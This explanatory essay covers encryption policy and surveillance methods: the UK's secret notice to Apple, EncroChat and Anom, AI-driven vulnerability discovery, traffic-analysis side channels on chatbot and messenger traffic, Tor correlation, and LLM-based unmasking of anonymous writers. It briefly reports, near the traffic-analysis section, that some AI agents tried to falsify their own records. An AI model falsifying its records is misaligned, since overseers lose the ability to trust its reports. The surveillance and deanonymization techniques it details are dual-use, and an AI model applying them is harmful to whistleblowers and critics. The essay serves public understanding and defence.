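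Apple's messaging app, iMessage, remains end-to-end encrypted in Britain, but that would protect Ana and Ben less than it seems to, because an ordinary iCloud backup contains either a person's messages or the key that opens them. If Ben backs up his phone this way, police with a warrant can get Ana's message about the missing logs from Apple, even if she has turned off her own backups.

The government has a reasonable case. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) quotes a spokesperson saying that Apple has helped the police for years and that the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so". Judges can already authorise a search of a suspect's home or car. Because Apple holds the keys to ordinary backups, the notice mostly preserves access that the police used to have. But people turned the setting on to end that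 access, and some, such as reporters with sources to protect, had good reasons.

### American objections and a partly secret case

The first notice reportedly covered customers everywhere, which angered the American government. Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, said that giving access to Americans' data would be "a clear and egregious violation" of their privacy. President Trump compared the notice to something "you hear about with China", according to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal's *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2025). On 19 August 2025 Gabbard announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. Eight days later the tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance, issued a document stating that the obligations applied to iCloud users worldwide. These were "assumed facts", which let lawyers argue a case without the government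 confirming anything, so the tribunal had not made a finding about what the notice required.

The Financial Times reported on 1 October that the Home Office had issued a second notice in September, this time limited to British users. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first challenge that month because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought another in July 2026. Privacy International, Liberty and two individuals have a separate case against the same powers.

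Throughout this time the government refused to say whether any notice existed. On 19 November 2026 the tribunal confirmed that one did, although the government had argued that even confirming this would damage national security. Crane (2026), in *Julian Milford KC, Christopher Knight KC and Raphael Hogarth in Apple case*, explains that the judges inferred that the government had authorised officials to brief the press about the notice. The government had also let Apple brief members of the American administration. Keenan and Basri (2026), in *The Ticker Tape*, write that no court had previously confirmed a specific surveillance order against the government's wishes.

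As of December 2026, the tribunal hasn't decided whether the notice is lawful, and its contents are still secret. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2026) expects a full hearing in the first half of 2027, parts of which will probably be held in private. A notice lapses after two years unless the Home Secretary renews or extends it, so one from September 2025 would last until September 2027.

The law barred Apple from telling its customers about the first notice. They learned of it because somebody told a reporter, presumably in private. So the public challenge to this surveillance power probably began with the kind of conversation that the weak claim is about.

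### Why the access is hard to confine

In *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), Abelson, Anderson, Schneier and twelve other computer scientists set out the standard technical objections to orders like this one. They wrote that modern messengers delete each key soon after using it, so that a thief who steals today's key can't open yesterday's messages. A service that has to open old messages for the police can't delete its keys this way. Building in police access also makes software more complicated, and keeping that access secret makes the software harder to test. Finally, whoever holds the keys becomes a target for attackers. Engineers would normally protect such valuable keys by storing them offline or splitting them among several people, but police want answers too quickly for that.

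The point about deleting keys matters less for backups, which have to stay readable for years, but the point about targets applies in full. A warrant may name one person, but the system that opens that person's backup can open everyone else's, so only rules and the staff who run it limit its use. FIPR (2025), a British foundation that studies information policy, adds that criminals could blackmail or threaten those staff.

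Access may be hard to limit to one country, even though Apple already treats British accounts differently. Computer Weekly's *Home Office issues new ‘backdoor’ order over Apple encryption* points out that Apple may have no way to tell a British citizen from an American living in Britain. A notice limited to British users would also expose messages from Americans abroad. If Ana works in California and Ben in London, his backup contains her half of their chat.

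Other governments would be a bigger problem because they could demand the same access, as they could with client-side scanning. Once Apple had built a way in for Britain, it could no longer tell China that none existed. Abelson and colleagues thought jurisdiction might be the greatest obstacle to giving police access to encrypted messages.

### What Salt Typhoon reached

A 1994 law known as CALEA requires American phone companies to build wiretap access into their networks. In 2024 investigators found that a Chinese hacking group called Salt Typhoon had broken into many of these networks. By December officials had counted about 80 affected companies in the United States and abroad, and the hackers had read or heard the communications of about 150 people, including some close to Trump. The FBI and CISA said the hackers had also copied information that American law enforcement had requested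 under court orders. Such information could show a foreign intelligence service whom the FBI is watching, which may be more useful to it than the calls themselves.

This hack is good evidence that intruders will seek out police access once they are inside a network, but weaker evidence that such access is what lets them in. Critics often present it as proof that police access let the hackers in. EPIC (2025), an American privacy group, writes that the hack succeeded by exploiting the wiretap system. But an FBI official said in Nextgov's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024) that the wiretap systems, which the hackers did get into, were one target among several and not always the way in. At two companies, the official said, the hackers had explored other parts of the network first.

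An older case from Greece supports the critics better. In 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders secretly switched on wiretapping software built into Vodafone's Greek network and used it to listen to about 100 phones, including the prime minister's. Without that software, they would have had to build their own. But Apple has held the keys to ordinary iCloud backups for more than a decade without any publicly known theft of them. A well-defended company can evidently protect such keys for a long time, though a single failure would do enormous damage.

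After the Salt Typhoon hackers broke into phone companies' networks, American officials advised people to use end-to-end encrypted apps for calls and texts. The FBI had warned for years that such encryption kept it from reading criminals' messages, but the same encryption was also the best available protection for customers of the hacked companies.

### The Strasbourg ruling on Telegram

The European Court of Human Rights ruled on a similar order in *Podchasov v. Russia* in February 2024. In 2017 Russia's security service had ordered the messaging app Telegram to hand over the information needed to decrypt the messages of six people suspected of terrorism. Telegram replied that it could not do this for their end-to-end encrypted chats without weakening encryption for everyone. Anton Podchasov, a Telegram user who was not one of the six, complained that the order threatened his privacy too.

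The court agreed with him. It held that a duty to decrypt end-to-end encrypted messages was disproportionate if it meant weakening encryption for all users. It also ruled against Russia for requiring services to store everyone's messages and for failing to prevent abuse by the security services, which could access the data directly.

Britain is still bound by the European Convention on Human Rights, so the ruling will matter at Apple's hearing. The government can fairly argue that its system has better safeguards, because a judge approves each warrant and Apple, not the police, opens the account. That answers the court's complaint about Russian officials' direct access to data. The argument is weaker on encryption, because the court was worried about the effect on users not named in any warrant.

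### EncroChat and Anom

EncroChat sold modified Android phones for about €1,000, plus €1,500 for six months' service. A user could wipe the phone by entering a special code. French police traced the company's servers to a data centre in Roubaix and copied them. With a French court's permission, they used the servers from 1 April 2020 to send an implant, a piece of hidden software, to the phones. The implant first copied stored messages, notes and contacts, then collected new messages as they arrived. The encryption still worked, but the police were reading the messages on the phones themselves. In mid-June EncroChat discovered the intrusion and told its customers to throw away their phones.

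The FBI ran Anom itself, so it did not need an implant to read the messages. In 2018 American prosecutors shut down Phantom Secure, an earlier company that sold encrypted phones to criminals. A man who had distributed its phones was developing a new brand, and he offered it to the FBI in the hope of a shorter sentence. The app secretly sent a copy of every message, along with the means to decrypt it, to a server the investigators controlled. Criminals recommended the phones to one another, and by the time police revealed the operation on 8 June 2021, gangs in more than 100 countries were using them.

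| | EncroChat | Anom |
|---|---|---|
| How police read messages | Implant on the phones | Hidden copy built into the app |
| Main period of collection | April to June 2020 | October 2019 to June 2021 |
| Size of the service | Over 60,000 users | About 12,000 devices |
| Material collected | About 115 million conversations | 27 million messages |
| Arrests | 6,558 by June 2023 | Over 800 by June 2021 |
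| Seizures | Nearly €900 million seized or frozen; over 100 tonnes of cocaine | Over $48 million in cash and cryptocurrency; over 8 tonnes of cocaine |

Most of these figures come from Europol and the FBI. The arrest totals aren't comparable, because Europol counted EncroChat arrests three years after the EncroChat operation, but counted Anom arrests on the day police announced the Anom operation. Still, both operations did a lot of good. Britain's National Crime Agency said in 2020 that EncroChat messages had helped it prevent more than 200 threats to life.

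AI would make it much cheaper to analyse the messages from a similar operation. If EncroChat's 115 million conversations averaged 200 tokens each, Claude Haiku 5.5 could read them all for $2,300. Police would no longer need to leave most of the messages unread, though they would still have to verify what the model found.

### Bystanders and secret evidence

The French implant went to every EncroChat phone it could reach, whoever owned it, although people often describe these operations as targeted. According to German court records, it affected about 32,500 users in 122 countries. Of the 380 phones used at least partly in France, investigators had linked 242 to crime, and the rest were either inactive or not yet fully assessed. Nobody had shown that the users of those remaining phones were guilty before the police copied their messages, though that does not establish that they were innocent.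 The French police invited legitimate users to ask for their data to be deleted, but users had to admit to owning one of the phones to do so.

Anom probably caught fewer bystanders, because a buyer usually had to know a criminal who sold the phones. The FBI arranged not to read messages from phones in the United States, where it would have faced stricter legal limits. Australian police checked those messages for threats to life instead.

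Defendants have challenged the EncroChat evidence in several countries. British law generally keeps messages intercepted in transit out of criminal trials. In 2021 the Court of Appeal in London ruled that the implant had taken the messages from the phones' memory, so juries could see them. In 2023 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal held that the National Crime Agency had lawfully used a targeted warrant, even though the warrant covered all of EncroChat's British users and was targeted only in the sense that they used the same service.

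The better objection is that defendants couldn't examine the implant to check that it had copied their messages completely and accurately, because France treated its workings as a defence secret. In April 2024 the EU's Court of Justice allowed prosecutors to obtain EncroChat data from another member state. But it said that if a defendant can't comment effectively on evidence that is likely to be decisive, criminal courts must disregard it. In September 2024 the European Court of Human Rights declined to consider a complaint by two British users, because they hadn't first gone to the French courts.

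The Anom evidence has fared well so far. In January 2025 Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted it, although the FBI had not told the German authorities which EU country hosted the server. (Journalists had already identified it as Lithuania.)

Treating a person's choice of app as evidence of guilt is also dangerous. Turkey convicted thousands of people of belonging to the movement it blames for the 2016 coup attempt, largely because they had used an encrypted messenger called ByLock. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that one of them, a teacher named Yüksel Yalçınkaya, had not received a fair trial. EncroChat was different, because police had evidence from many investigations that criminals relied on it. But if a government can treat the users of one app as suspects, the officials organizing against their minister have a reason to avoid any app that few of their colleagues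 use.

### Slow, costly and fragile

Police say that operations like these can't replace access through the provider. French investigators first came across EncroChat's phones in 2017 and could read the messages on them for only ten weeks in 2020. The operation also depended on thousands of criminals choosing the same service and on its servers being in France. Such an operation doesn't help a detective who has a warrant for one iPhone and is looking for a child who went missing that morning. Hacking a single phone can be expensive. In 2016 the FBI paid about $900,000 to get into the iPhone of one of the attackers in San Bernardino, California. A method like that can stop working as soon as the manufacturer fixes the flaw it relies on.

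FIPR replies that police have other sources, including informants, financial records and communications data, and that British law already lets them hack a suspect's device. Because hacking is expensive, the police also have to choose their targets carefully, which protects everyone else. A notice wouldn't have worked on EncroChat, which sold phones to criminals and had little reason to obey. If the police can open ordinary backups, the most careful criminals will turn theirs off, and the notice will work mainly against careless ones.

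The police case for access to encrypted data is most convincing for urgent investigations of people who use ordinary phones. Careless criminals are still worth catching, and a detective looking for a missing child may need a phone backup more than an informant. The case is much weaker for organized crime, where hacking and infiltration have produced the best results.

### When AI finds the flaws

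AI could make hacking cheaper and faster, which would remove much of the police case for general orders. In August 2025, AI systems in the final of a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, found 86% of the flaws the organizers had planted in widely used software, at an average cost of about $152 per task. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

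To read someone's messages, an attacker who has found a flaw still has to turn it into an exploit, a working method of breaking in, and a modern phone usually takes several exploits in a row. Models have also improved at writing exploits. In an Anthropic test on part of the Firefox browser, with some of its defences removed, an older Claude model produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

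Manufacturers can use the same models to find and fix flaws first, which would improve security but hinder police who rely on keeping a flaw secret. In 2017 Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND estimated, from a collection of about 200 exploits, that outsiders discovered 5.7% of the underlying flaws within a year. At that rate, a flaw known only to the police has an 89% chance of staying secret for two years. If AI raised the yearly rate to 50%, the chance would fall to 25%. The police could lose their access if the manufacturer found the flaw, and everyone who uses the phone would be at risk if a criminal did.

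Police can use a publicly known flaw to get into a suspect's phone if the suspect hasn't installed the fix. Many people use old phones that no longer get updates, and AI can help turn a published fix into an exploit for phones that don't have it. Police with a warrant will therefore probably find targeted access easier over the next few years, which weakens the case for orders like the one to Apple. AI also makes these orders riskier, because intruders trying to reach a company's keys will have the same tools. If manufacturers eventually fix most flaws before anyone can use them, the police will have a stronger argument for general orders than they do now.

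Cheap hacking would be bad for the ten officials. At $900,000 a phone, the price the FBI paid in 2016, breaking into all their phones would cost their minister $9 million, and somebody would have to approve the budget. At $1,000 a phone, it would cost $10,000, which the minister could hide in an ordinary budget. End-to-end encryption wouldn't protect the organizer's five conversations once the phones were hacked. Installing updates promptly would help her, but every colleague she writes to would have to do the same.

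## What encrypted traffic reveals to a trained classifier

In traffic analysis, someone watching the network records the size and timing of each packet, the small unit in which networks carry data, and trains a classifier to guess what the encrypted packets contain. Unlike hacking a phone, this doesn't require a flaw that the manufacturer may fix or an intrusion that the owner may notice. Researchers have recently tried it on conversations with AI chatbots. They have done similar work for longer on messages between people, which matter more for correcting AI.

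### Why a chatbot's answer leaks

Suppose that Ana, before she writes to Ben, asks a chatbot whether she may legally tell a regulator about the missing logs. The model produces its answer one token at a time, and most services stream it, sending each token as soon as it is ready so that she can start reading. TLS, the usual encryption for websites, scrambles each piece but adds only a fixed amount to its length. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *NetEcho* that each packet from DeepSeek's chatbot carried 102 bytes of fixed data besides the text. A 112-byte packet therefore held ten characters, which could be the word "regulator" with a space before it or many other strings.

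Many different sentences share the same token lengths. Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, count at least 795,600 ways to complete "She has a ___ and a ___" with a four-letter noun and a five-letter one. But chatbots write predictably and often repeat phrases, so Weiss and colleagues trained a language model on sample answers to reconstruct sentences from token lengths. It accurately reconstructed 27% of a chatbot's answers and identified the topic of 53%.

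Some companies then began adding random filler to their packets or sending several tokens together. In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tried to detect only whether a conversation was about one particular topic, a more modest approach that might still work despite these changes.

### Whisper Leak

The researchers had a language model write 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering, such as "Is it illegal to clean dirty money?" They put each version to 28 AI models 100 times. For comparison, they asked 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, on topics such as plant cells and coding courses, once each. They inserted extra spaces at random so that the services wouldn't reuse a stored answer. For every answer, they recorded the sizes of the encrypted pieces and the time between them.

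McDonald and Bar Or trained three kinds of classifier on these numbers: a set of decision trees, a neural network that processes sequences in order, and a small language model. For the language model, they turned each size and gap into a kind of word. They kept 20 of the 100 versions for testing, so the classifiers had to recognize answers to wordings that weren't in the training data.

Lowering a classifier's threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision. The researchers plotted precision against recall at every threshold and measured the area under the curve, known as AUPRC. A perfect classifier scores 100%, while one that guesses at random scores about 46%, the share of targets in this test.

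The best classifier scored above 97% on 17 of the 28 models, including models from OpenAI, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI. It did worse on Google's Gemini models (82% to 84%) and Amazon's Nova models (71% to 78%). Packet sizes usually mattered most. On Mistral Large, a classifier using only packet sizes scored 100%, and one using only timing scored 64%.

### Watching a million conversations

Nearly half of the test conversations were about money laundering, but almost none would be on a real network. McDonald and Bar Or therefore estimated precision at a ratio of 10,000 ordinary conversations to each one about money laundering. Estimated precision was 100% at 5%, 10% and 20% recall for 17 models, and still 100% at 50% recall for eight of them.

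A million conversations would include about 100 targets at that ratio. With 20% recall and 100% precision, the watcher correctly flags 20 people and misses the other 80. That is too few for police who want to find every target, but enough if the aim is to frighten the rest.

However, the 100% precision is less certain than it looks. For three OpenAI models and one from Alibaba, precision falls to exactly 10.5% at 50% recall, which is what a single false alarm among 2,343 background questions would produce. Since 2,343 is a fifth of 11,716, the test probably contained about that many background questions, and 100% precision means that none of them caused a false alarm. If the true false-alarm rate were one in 2,343, a test of this size would still show no false alarms 37% of the time.

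| Recall and false-alarm rate | Targets flagged | Others flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, no false alarms | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| 20%, one in 2,343 | 20 | 427 | 4.5% |
| 50%, one in 2,343 | 50 | 427 | 10.5% |

This watcher has no text for a stronger model to check, but he can wait until the same person is flagged twice. If the classifier catches 20% of conversations about the topic, someone who has ten of them has a 62% chance of being flagged at least twice. For someone who has ten ordinary conversations, the chance is less than one in 100,000, even at the higher false-alarm rate.

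But an accountant who asks about tax evasion every day could easily be falsely flagged twice. Few of the random Quora questions were likely to be that close to the target topic, so the test was probably too easy. The researchers also recorded clean traffic from cloud computers and knew which model was answering. A real watcher would have to separate the chatbot's packets from the other traffic on a busy connection. Microsoft describes the precision figures as projections limited by the test data.

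Other differences between the experiment and real surveillance would help the watcher. The experiment used single questions, and a longer conversation probably reveals more. The researchers collected about 121,000 conversations with GPT-4o, and their classifiers kept improving as the training data grew. A government could collect far more, and could train a classifier on questions about protests or whistleblower law as easily as on money laundering.

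### What the defenses leave

McDonald and Bar Or tested three defenses on GPT-4o mini, a model on which batching worked unusually badly.

| Defense | Cost | AUPRC before and after | Use by providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding: random text added to each piece | Some extra data | 97.5% to 92.9% | OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral, Cloudflare |
| Batching: five tokens sent together | Text appears in jumps | 98.2% to 94.8% | Google, Anthropic and Alibaba group tokens, probably for other reasons |
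| Injection: fake packets at random intervals | Two to three times the traffic | 98.1% to 93.3% | None reported |

Padding hides the length of each token but not its timing. Sending tokens in batches of five or more removed most of the risk for most models, but the attack still scored 99% on Alibaba's Qwen models, which already sent between four and five tokens at a time.

A fall of four or five points can make a big difference when targets are rare. In the main experiment, the classifier scored 93.4% on Microsoft's hosted version of GPT-4o mini without padding. Its estimated precision was 100% at 5% recall but only 2.3% at 10% recall, or about one correct flag in 43. Microsoft's view that its padding makes this attack impractical therefore seems reasonable, at least until someone builds a better classifier.

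The researchers told the providers about the problem in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI had fixed it by August, Mistral by September and Microsoft by October. Others declined to act or never replied.

Many companies build chatbots on a model from OpenAI or another provider, and the provider's fix may not protect the people who use them. The provider may pad or batch what it sends to the company's server, but the server often passes the answer on to the user one token at a time, without padding. Zhang and colleagues examined seven common arrangements and found full protection in only one, the chatbots that large providers such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic run themselves.

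In the *NetEcho* attack, the watcher sends many questions to the same application, records the traffic, and looks for recordings that resemble the victim's. A language model then writes a conversation that fits the observed lengths. Zhang and colleagues recovered about 70% of the information in each conversation, but they tested the attack mainly on medical and legal questions that followed fixed patterns, which makes guessing much easier. *NetEcho* is therefore strong evidence that the defenses have gaps, but weaker evidence that anyone could reconstruct what Ana asked. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) describes the existing defenses as largely effective against earlier methods of reconstructing dialogue.

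Schneier's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* (February 2026) describes another leak. To save time, many services use a quick method to draft several tokens, which the main model then accepts or rejects. Predictable text arrives in larger bursts because the main model accepts more of the draft. In tests on research systems, an observer could use this pattern to identify, with more than 75% accuracy, which of 50 prompts a user had sent. With one drafting method, accuracy fell to 24% when the answers were more random.

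Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) published a broader test, *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, in September. They recorded 60,000 conversations with ten models and tried to sort them into six categories, such as coding and mathematics. Using only the traffic from the answers, they picked the right category 67% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. They also recorded small teams of AI agents and identified, with up to 91% accuracy, which of ten kinds of task a team was doing. Without any information about size, accuracy was still 54% to 59%, so padding alone wouldn't hide what the agents were doing.

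Pouryousef and colleagues ran the models on their own server, without the commercial providers' defenses, and every recording belonged to a category the classifier had been trained on. Telling code from mathematics also doesn't show that a classifier could tell which employee is thinking of going to a regulator. Some watchers may not need a classifier, since Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026) found in *Penny for Your Prompts* that 21 of 42 chatbot sites sent conversation titles to outside tracking companies.

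Security teams also use traffic analysis to find malware. An infected computer often contacts its controller at regular intervals, and staff can spot the pattern without decrypting anyone's messages. They might also use traffic analysis to notice AI agents working on something other than their assigned task. That evidence wouldn't depend on the agents' own records, which some of OpenAI's agents tried to falsify in July. A ban on traffic analysis could easily backfire, because employees would have less privacy if security teams could find malware only by decrypting everything.

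### Who is in the group

Ana's messages to Ben are short and the app sends each one whole, so a classifier can infer little about the topic from their traffic, though it can infer much more about who is talking to whom.

Bahramali, Houmansadr and colleagues (2020), in *Practical Traffic Analysis Attacks on Secure Messaging Applications*, showed how a government could identify the members of a group on Telegram, WhatsApp or Signal. If the group is open, the government can join it and record the time and size of each message. It also taps the internet connections of people it suspects. If a suspect's phone sends or receives encrypted bursts that match the messages in time and size, that person is probably in the group.

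With 15 minutes of Telegram traffic, the method identified a channel's administrator with 94% accuracy and wrongly matched one user in 1,000. With an hour of traffic, it wrongly matched one in 20,000. Among a million users, it would wrongly match 1,000 people after 15 minutes and 50 after an hour. Using a VPN, which routes traffic through another company's server, while also browsing the web reduced the accuracy from 93% to 70%. A modest amount of cover traffic (dummy messages) reduced it to 62%.

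A watcher can sometimes identify the members of a private group without joining it. Signal's sealed sender feature hides the sender's identity from Signal's own servers. But when someone writes to a group, each recipient's phone sends back a delivery receipt, so the sender gets a burst of them. *No safety in numbers* (2023) describes how a watcher who can see only who receives messages could identify the group by checking which phones repeatedly receive something just before that sender's bursts. The example is a group of three who are all online, so it shows that the leak exists but not how well the method would work on a busy service.

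The Intercept's *This Undisclosed WhatsApp Vulnerability Lets Governments See Who You Message* (2024) describes a March 2024 internal warning from WhatsApp's security team that governments could work out "who is in a group together, who is messaging who". A government could identify a group's members because each message sends data of exactly the same size to all of them at once. It would need to see all the members' connections, so the method works best when they live in one country and its government controls the network. Delaying messages would help disguise this pattern, but it would also make the app feel slower for two billion people.

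### Matching the two ends of Tor

People use the Tor network to hide which sites and services they visit. It sends their traffic through three computers run by volunteers, called relays. The first relay has the user's IP address and the last has the destination's, but neither has both. Someone who watches the traffic at both ends can try to match users to destinations, because a burst of data that enters Tor soon comes out the other side.

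Earlier researchers usually assumed that the watcher had recorded every packet and that every connection entering Tor had a match among those he saw leaving it. Wu, Divakaran and colleagues (2025), in *RECTor*, dropped both assumptions. They tested a neural network on 500 connections entering Tor and 500 leaving it, with only 50 true matches between the two sets. The network found 70% of those matches, with a false-positive rate of 20%.

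That is better than earlier methods, but it would be poor evidence against anyone. Even if the 20% applied only to the 450 connections without a match, the watcher would get 90 false matches along with 35 true ones. If it applied to every possible pair, there would be about 50,000 false matches. The data also came from automated visits to 100 popular websites, and Wu and colleagues say that recognizing visits to unfamiliar sites is an open problem. However, comparing the 500 connections took only six thousandths of a second, so a watcher could quickly narrow down a list of suspects before investigating them in other ways.

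### What states have done

The clearest public example of a state using timing to identify someone is a German child abuse investigation. Police looking for a suspect monitored Tor relays for a long time, according to SecurityWeek's *Tor Responds to Reports of German Police Deanonymizing Users*. The suspect used Ricochet, a chat program that runs over Tor, and timing analysis led the police to the relay he used to enter the network. Gizmodo's *Tor Network Denies Report That Anonymity Is Completely Canceled* reports that they then got a court order requiring a telecoms company to identify customers who had connected to that relay.

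This happened between 2019 and 2021, and the older version of Ricochet lacked protections that Tor had introduced in 2018. In Blueprint for Free Speech's *Statement from Ricochet-Refresh regarding recent stories in German media*, the developers of Ricochet's successor said they had seen no evidence of the attack and knew of no case involving their current version. The case shows that patient police can identify one person with a court's help, but not that they can routinely identify Tor users.

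People who send documents to reporters may be easier to find. Daniel Mossbrucker, a journalist who covers surveillance, told DW that timing analysis usually works better on whistleblowing platforms because little happens there until a source sends something, often a very large file. In 2014, the Tor Project found relays that altered Tor traffic to identify visitors to hidden sites. It later attributed the attack to researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, and a 2016 federal court order confirmed that the university's Software Engineering Institute had identified a Tor user. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *How the Tor traffic confirmation attack affects SecureDrop users* warned sources who had used SecureDrop, which news organizations use to receive documents, to assume that the attack had affected them.

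The evidence about messaging apps is thinner. In 2023 The New York Times obtained documents from Russian companies that sell surveillance tools to the state. One program couldn't read messages on Telegram, Signal or WhatsApp but could detect calls and file transfers and map a person's relationships, according to Asia-Plus' *Russian companies reportedly looking to export internet traffic monitor systems*. Such documents show what the companies offered but not how often the program was right. WhatsApp's engineers wrote of "ongoing exploitation" but described no specific case, and Meta called the problem theoretical. Donncha Ó Cearbhaill, who runs Amnesty International's security lab, told The Intercept it was an open question whether such attacks would work reliably across a whole country.

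### Ten phones are easier than a million

A minister who wants to know which of his ten officials are organizing against him needs to watch only their ten phones. If each phone receives about 86 messages a day at random times, or one every thousand seconds on average, two unconnected phones will receive a message in the same second about once every 12 days. If six of the officials start a group chat and send a total of 20 messages a day, any two of their phones will receive a message together about 13 times a day.

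Ten officials form 45 pairs, so the minister's office would see only about four chance coincidences a day. A million phones would produce about 43 billion. Traffic analysis therefore works much better on a short list of suspects than on a whole population. This makes people who want to correct an AI system from inside an organization easier to identify, because their names are already on the staff list.

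Real messages don't arrive at random. Colleagues also share harmless groups, such as one for arranging lunch, and the minister could confuse these with the organizer's, as could anyone who maps contacts without reading the messages. The organizer might do better to approach her five colleagues one at a time, since officials message one another every day. But if six people who have never shared a group start one on the evening he orders a new list, the minister may not care what they are writing and can move them to other departments in the morning.

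## Language models that identify anonymous writers

Traffic analysis needs access to someone's connection, but finding out who wrote an anonymous post may take only the post, because people reveal who they are by what they mention and how they write. Suppose Ana gives up on reaching Ben and posts her warning about the missing logs on a public forum under a false name. Encryption protects the post on its way to the forum, and Tor can hide where it came from, but her employer can read it once she publishes it.

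Investigators could always try to identify an anonymous writer by hand, but it took skill and hours of work, so they mostly did it only for important targets. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson et al., 2026) tests how much of that work language models can do.

### An agent that starts from a profile

In one set of tests, the researchers gave an AI agent a description of a person and had it search the web for the person's name. To be able to check the answers, they chose 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. A model wrote each description by summarizing the user's posts and removing names, links and account handles. The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and declined to answer for nearly all the rest. Its recall was 67% and its precision was 90%. Each attempt cost $1 to $4, so an employer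 could investigate 100 anonymous critics for at most $400.

The agent did less well on Reddit. It identified 13 of 25 academics and gave five wrong answers. Of 36 people who had asked for career advice, it identified 9 and gave one wrong answer. The career posts contained fewer distinctive details.

The researchers also tested the agent on people who had not revealed their identities. They used interviews in which an AI asked people about their use of AI at work, which Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. Of the 125 scientists interviewed, the researchers tested 33 who had discussed their past research. The agent seems to have named nine correctly and two wrongly, but the researchers could check the names only by comparing the interviews with public profiles, and no interviewee confirmed a match.

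Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, later examined all 1,250 interviews in the collection, most with people who weren't scientists. They found 43 matches they considered verified, or 3.4%. This rate is a better guide to the risk for an ordinary participant, though they used a small model for their direct attempts and a stronger one might have found more.

### Matching two sets of accounts

Lermen and colleagues also built a four-stage system that compares two collections of accounts and looks for pairs belonging to the same person.

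1. A model extracts identifying details from each person's posts, such as a profession, a city or an unusual hobby.
2. Software searches the other collection for the most similar profiles.
3. A more capable model compares the best candidates and picks one, or none.
4. The system answers only if it is confident enough.

| Test | How the researchers knew the true match | Candidates | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
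|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts | Users had linked the two themselves | 89,000 | 54% to 55% | 33% or 45% |
| Reddit users across film forums | Researchers split each user's posts by forum | 9,781 | 8.5% | 2.8% |
| Reddit users before and after a one-year gap | Researchers split each user's posts by date | 10,000 | 67% | 38% |

The paper gives two different figures for LinkedIn at 99% precision, so the higher one, which its introduction features, needs some caution.

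For comparison, the researchers adapted a 2008 method that matched anonymous Netflix film ratings to public profiles on the film site IMDb. It gives more weight to rare features, since two accounts that both rated an obscure film are more likely to belong to the same person than two that both rated a hit. The adapted version used employers, cities and programming languages instead of films, and found 0.1% of the LinkedIn matches at 99% precision.

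This makes the older method look worse than it is, because it was designed for tables of ratings. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) returned to the Netflix problem and gave each method very little information about each person. The older method still identified 56.0% of people, while AI agents identified 79.2%. Language models mainly add the ability to use ordinary prose, which is what most people leave online.

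Recall falls slowly as the number of candidates grows. These are the LinkedIn results at 90% precision:

| Candidates | Similarity search alone | With a model comparing the best candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 48% | 68% |
| 89,000 | 27% | 55% |
| 1 million (projected) | 12% | 45% |
| 100 million (projected) | 0% | 27% |

The minister has only ten officials to choose from, but his chances are probably lower than the 90% in the top row. Ten random Hacker News users are likely to differ in job and city, while his officials share both. He would have to rely more on how they write, and he has years of their memos to compare.

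The table's figures also depend on everyone the system looks for having an account among the candidates. Lermen and colleagues report that if only one person in 10,000 did, the system would still find about 9% of the true matches at 90% precision. The evidence for this is thin. In a million searches, 100 people would have a match and the system would find nine of them, so 90% precision allows only one wrong answer. The researchers tested 5,000 people without a match, far too few to measure such a low error rate. A test of that size could easily miss an error rate of one in 5,000. At that rate, a million searches would produce about 200 wrong answers and nine right ones.

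### Were these people really hiding?

The security blog flyingpenguin argues in *AI Security Researchers Getting Better at Crying Wolf About Privacy* that the study proves little because it defeats only "casual pseudonymity", which is like finding someone in a forest who is wearing an orange vest.

Lermen and colleagues concede that people who link their accounts may never have cared much about anonymity, and that two halves of one Reddit account resemble each other more than a person's official account resembles a secret one. For ethical reasons, they didn't try to unmask real pseudonymous users of either site. They argue that recall may be lower in real use but that wrong guesses shouldn't become more common. Even if they are right, lower recall would reduce precision. If the system found half as many true matches in the LinkedIn test and made the same number of mistakes, its precision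 would fall from 90% to about 82%.

But most people who discover something worth reporting have only casual pseudonymity. Until last week Ana had no reason to be careful, so she may have spent years discussing programming, her city and her dog under the name she now uses to post a warning.

### One text and no searching

Newer models can sometimes name an author without looking anything up. In The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, the journalist Kelsey Piper recounts giving Claude Opus 4.7 125 words of an unpublished column in April 2026, and it named her. It also identified her from a school progress report and a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier. *Claude knows who you are* (2026) reports the same result for its own writer, who calls himself one of the most minor internet personalities. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly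 difficult* (2026) reports that the journalist Tom Chivers was also identified, but he used a passage from his 2019 book, which may have been in the model's training data.

A larger study, *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), avoids that problem. It used 15,136 anonymous reviews of papers submitted to a 2020 machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had ever been public, but one of the researchers had helped run the conference and could check the answers. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews. On a sample of 2,000 reviews, its accuracy rose from 55% to 76% when the prompt included a list of 3,672 possible reviewers, the kind of list an employer looking for an anonymous critic already has.

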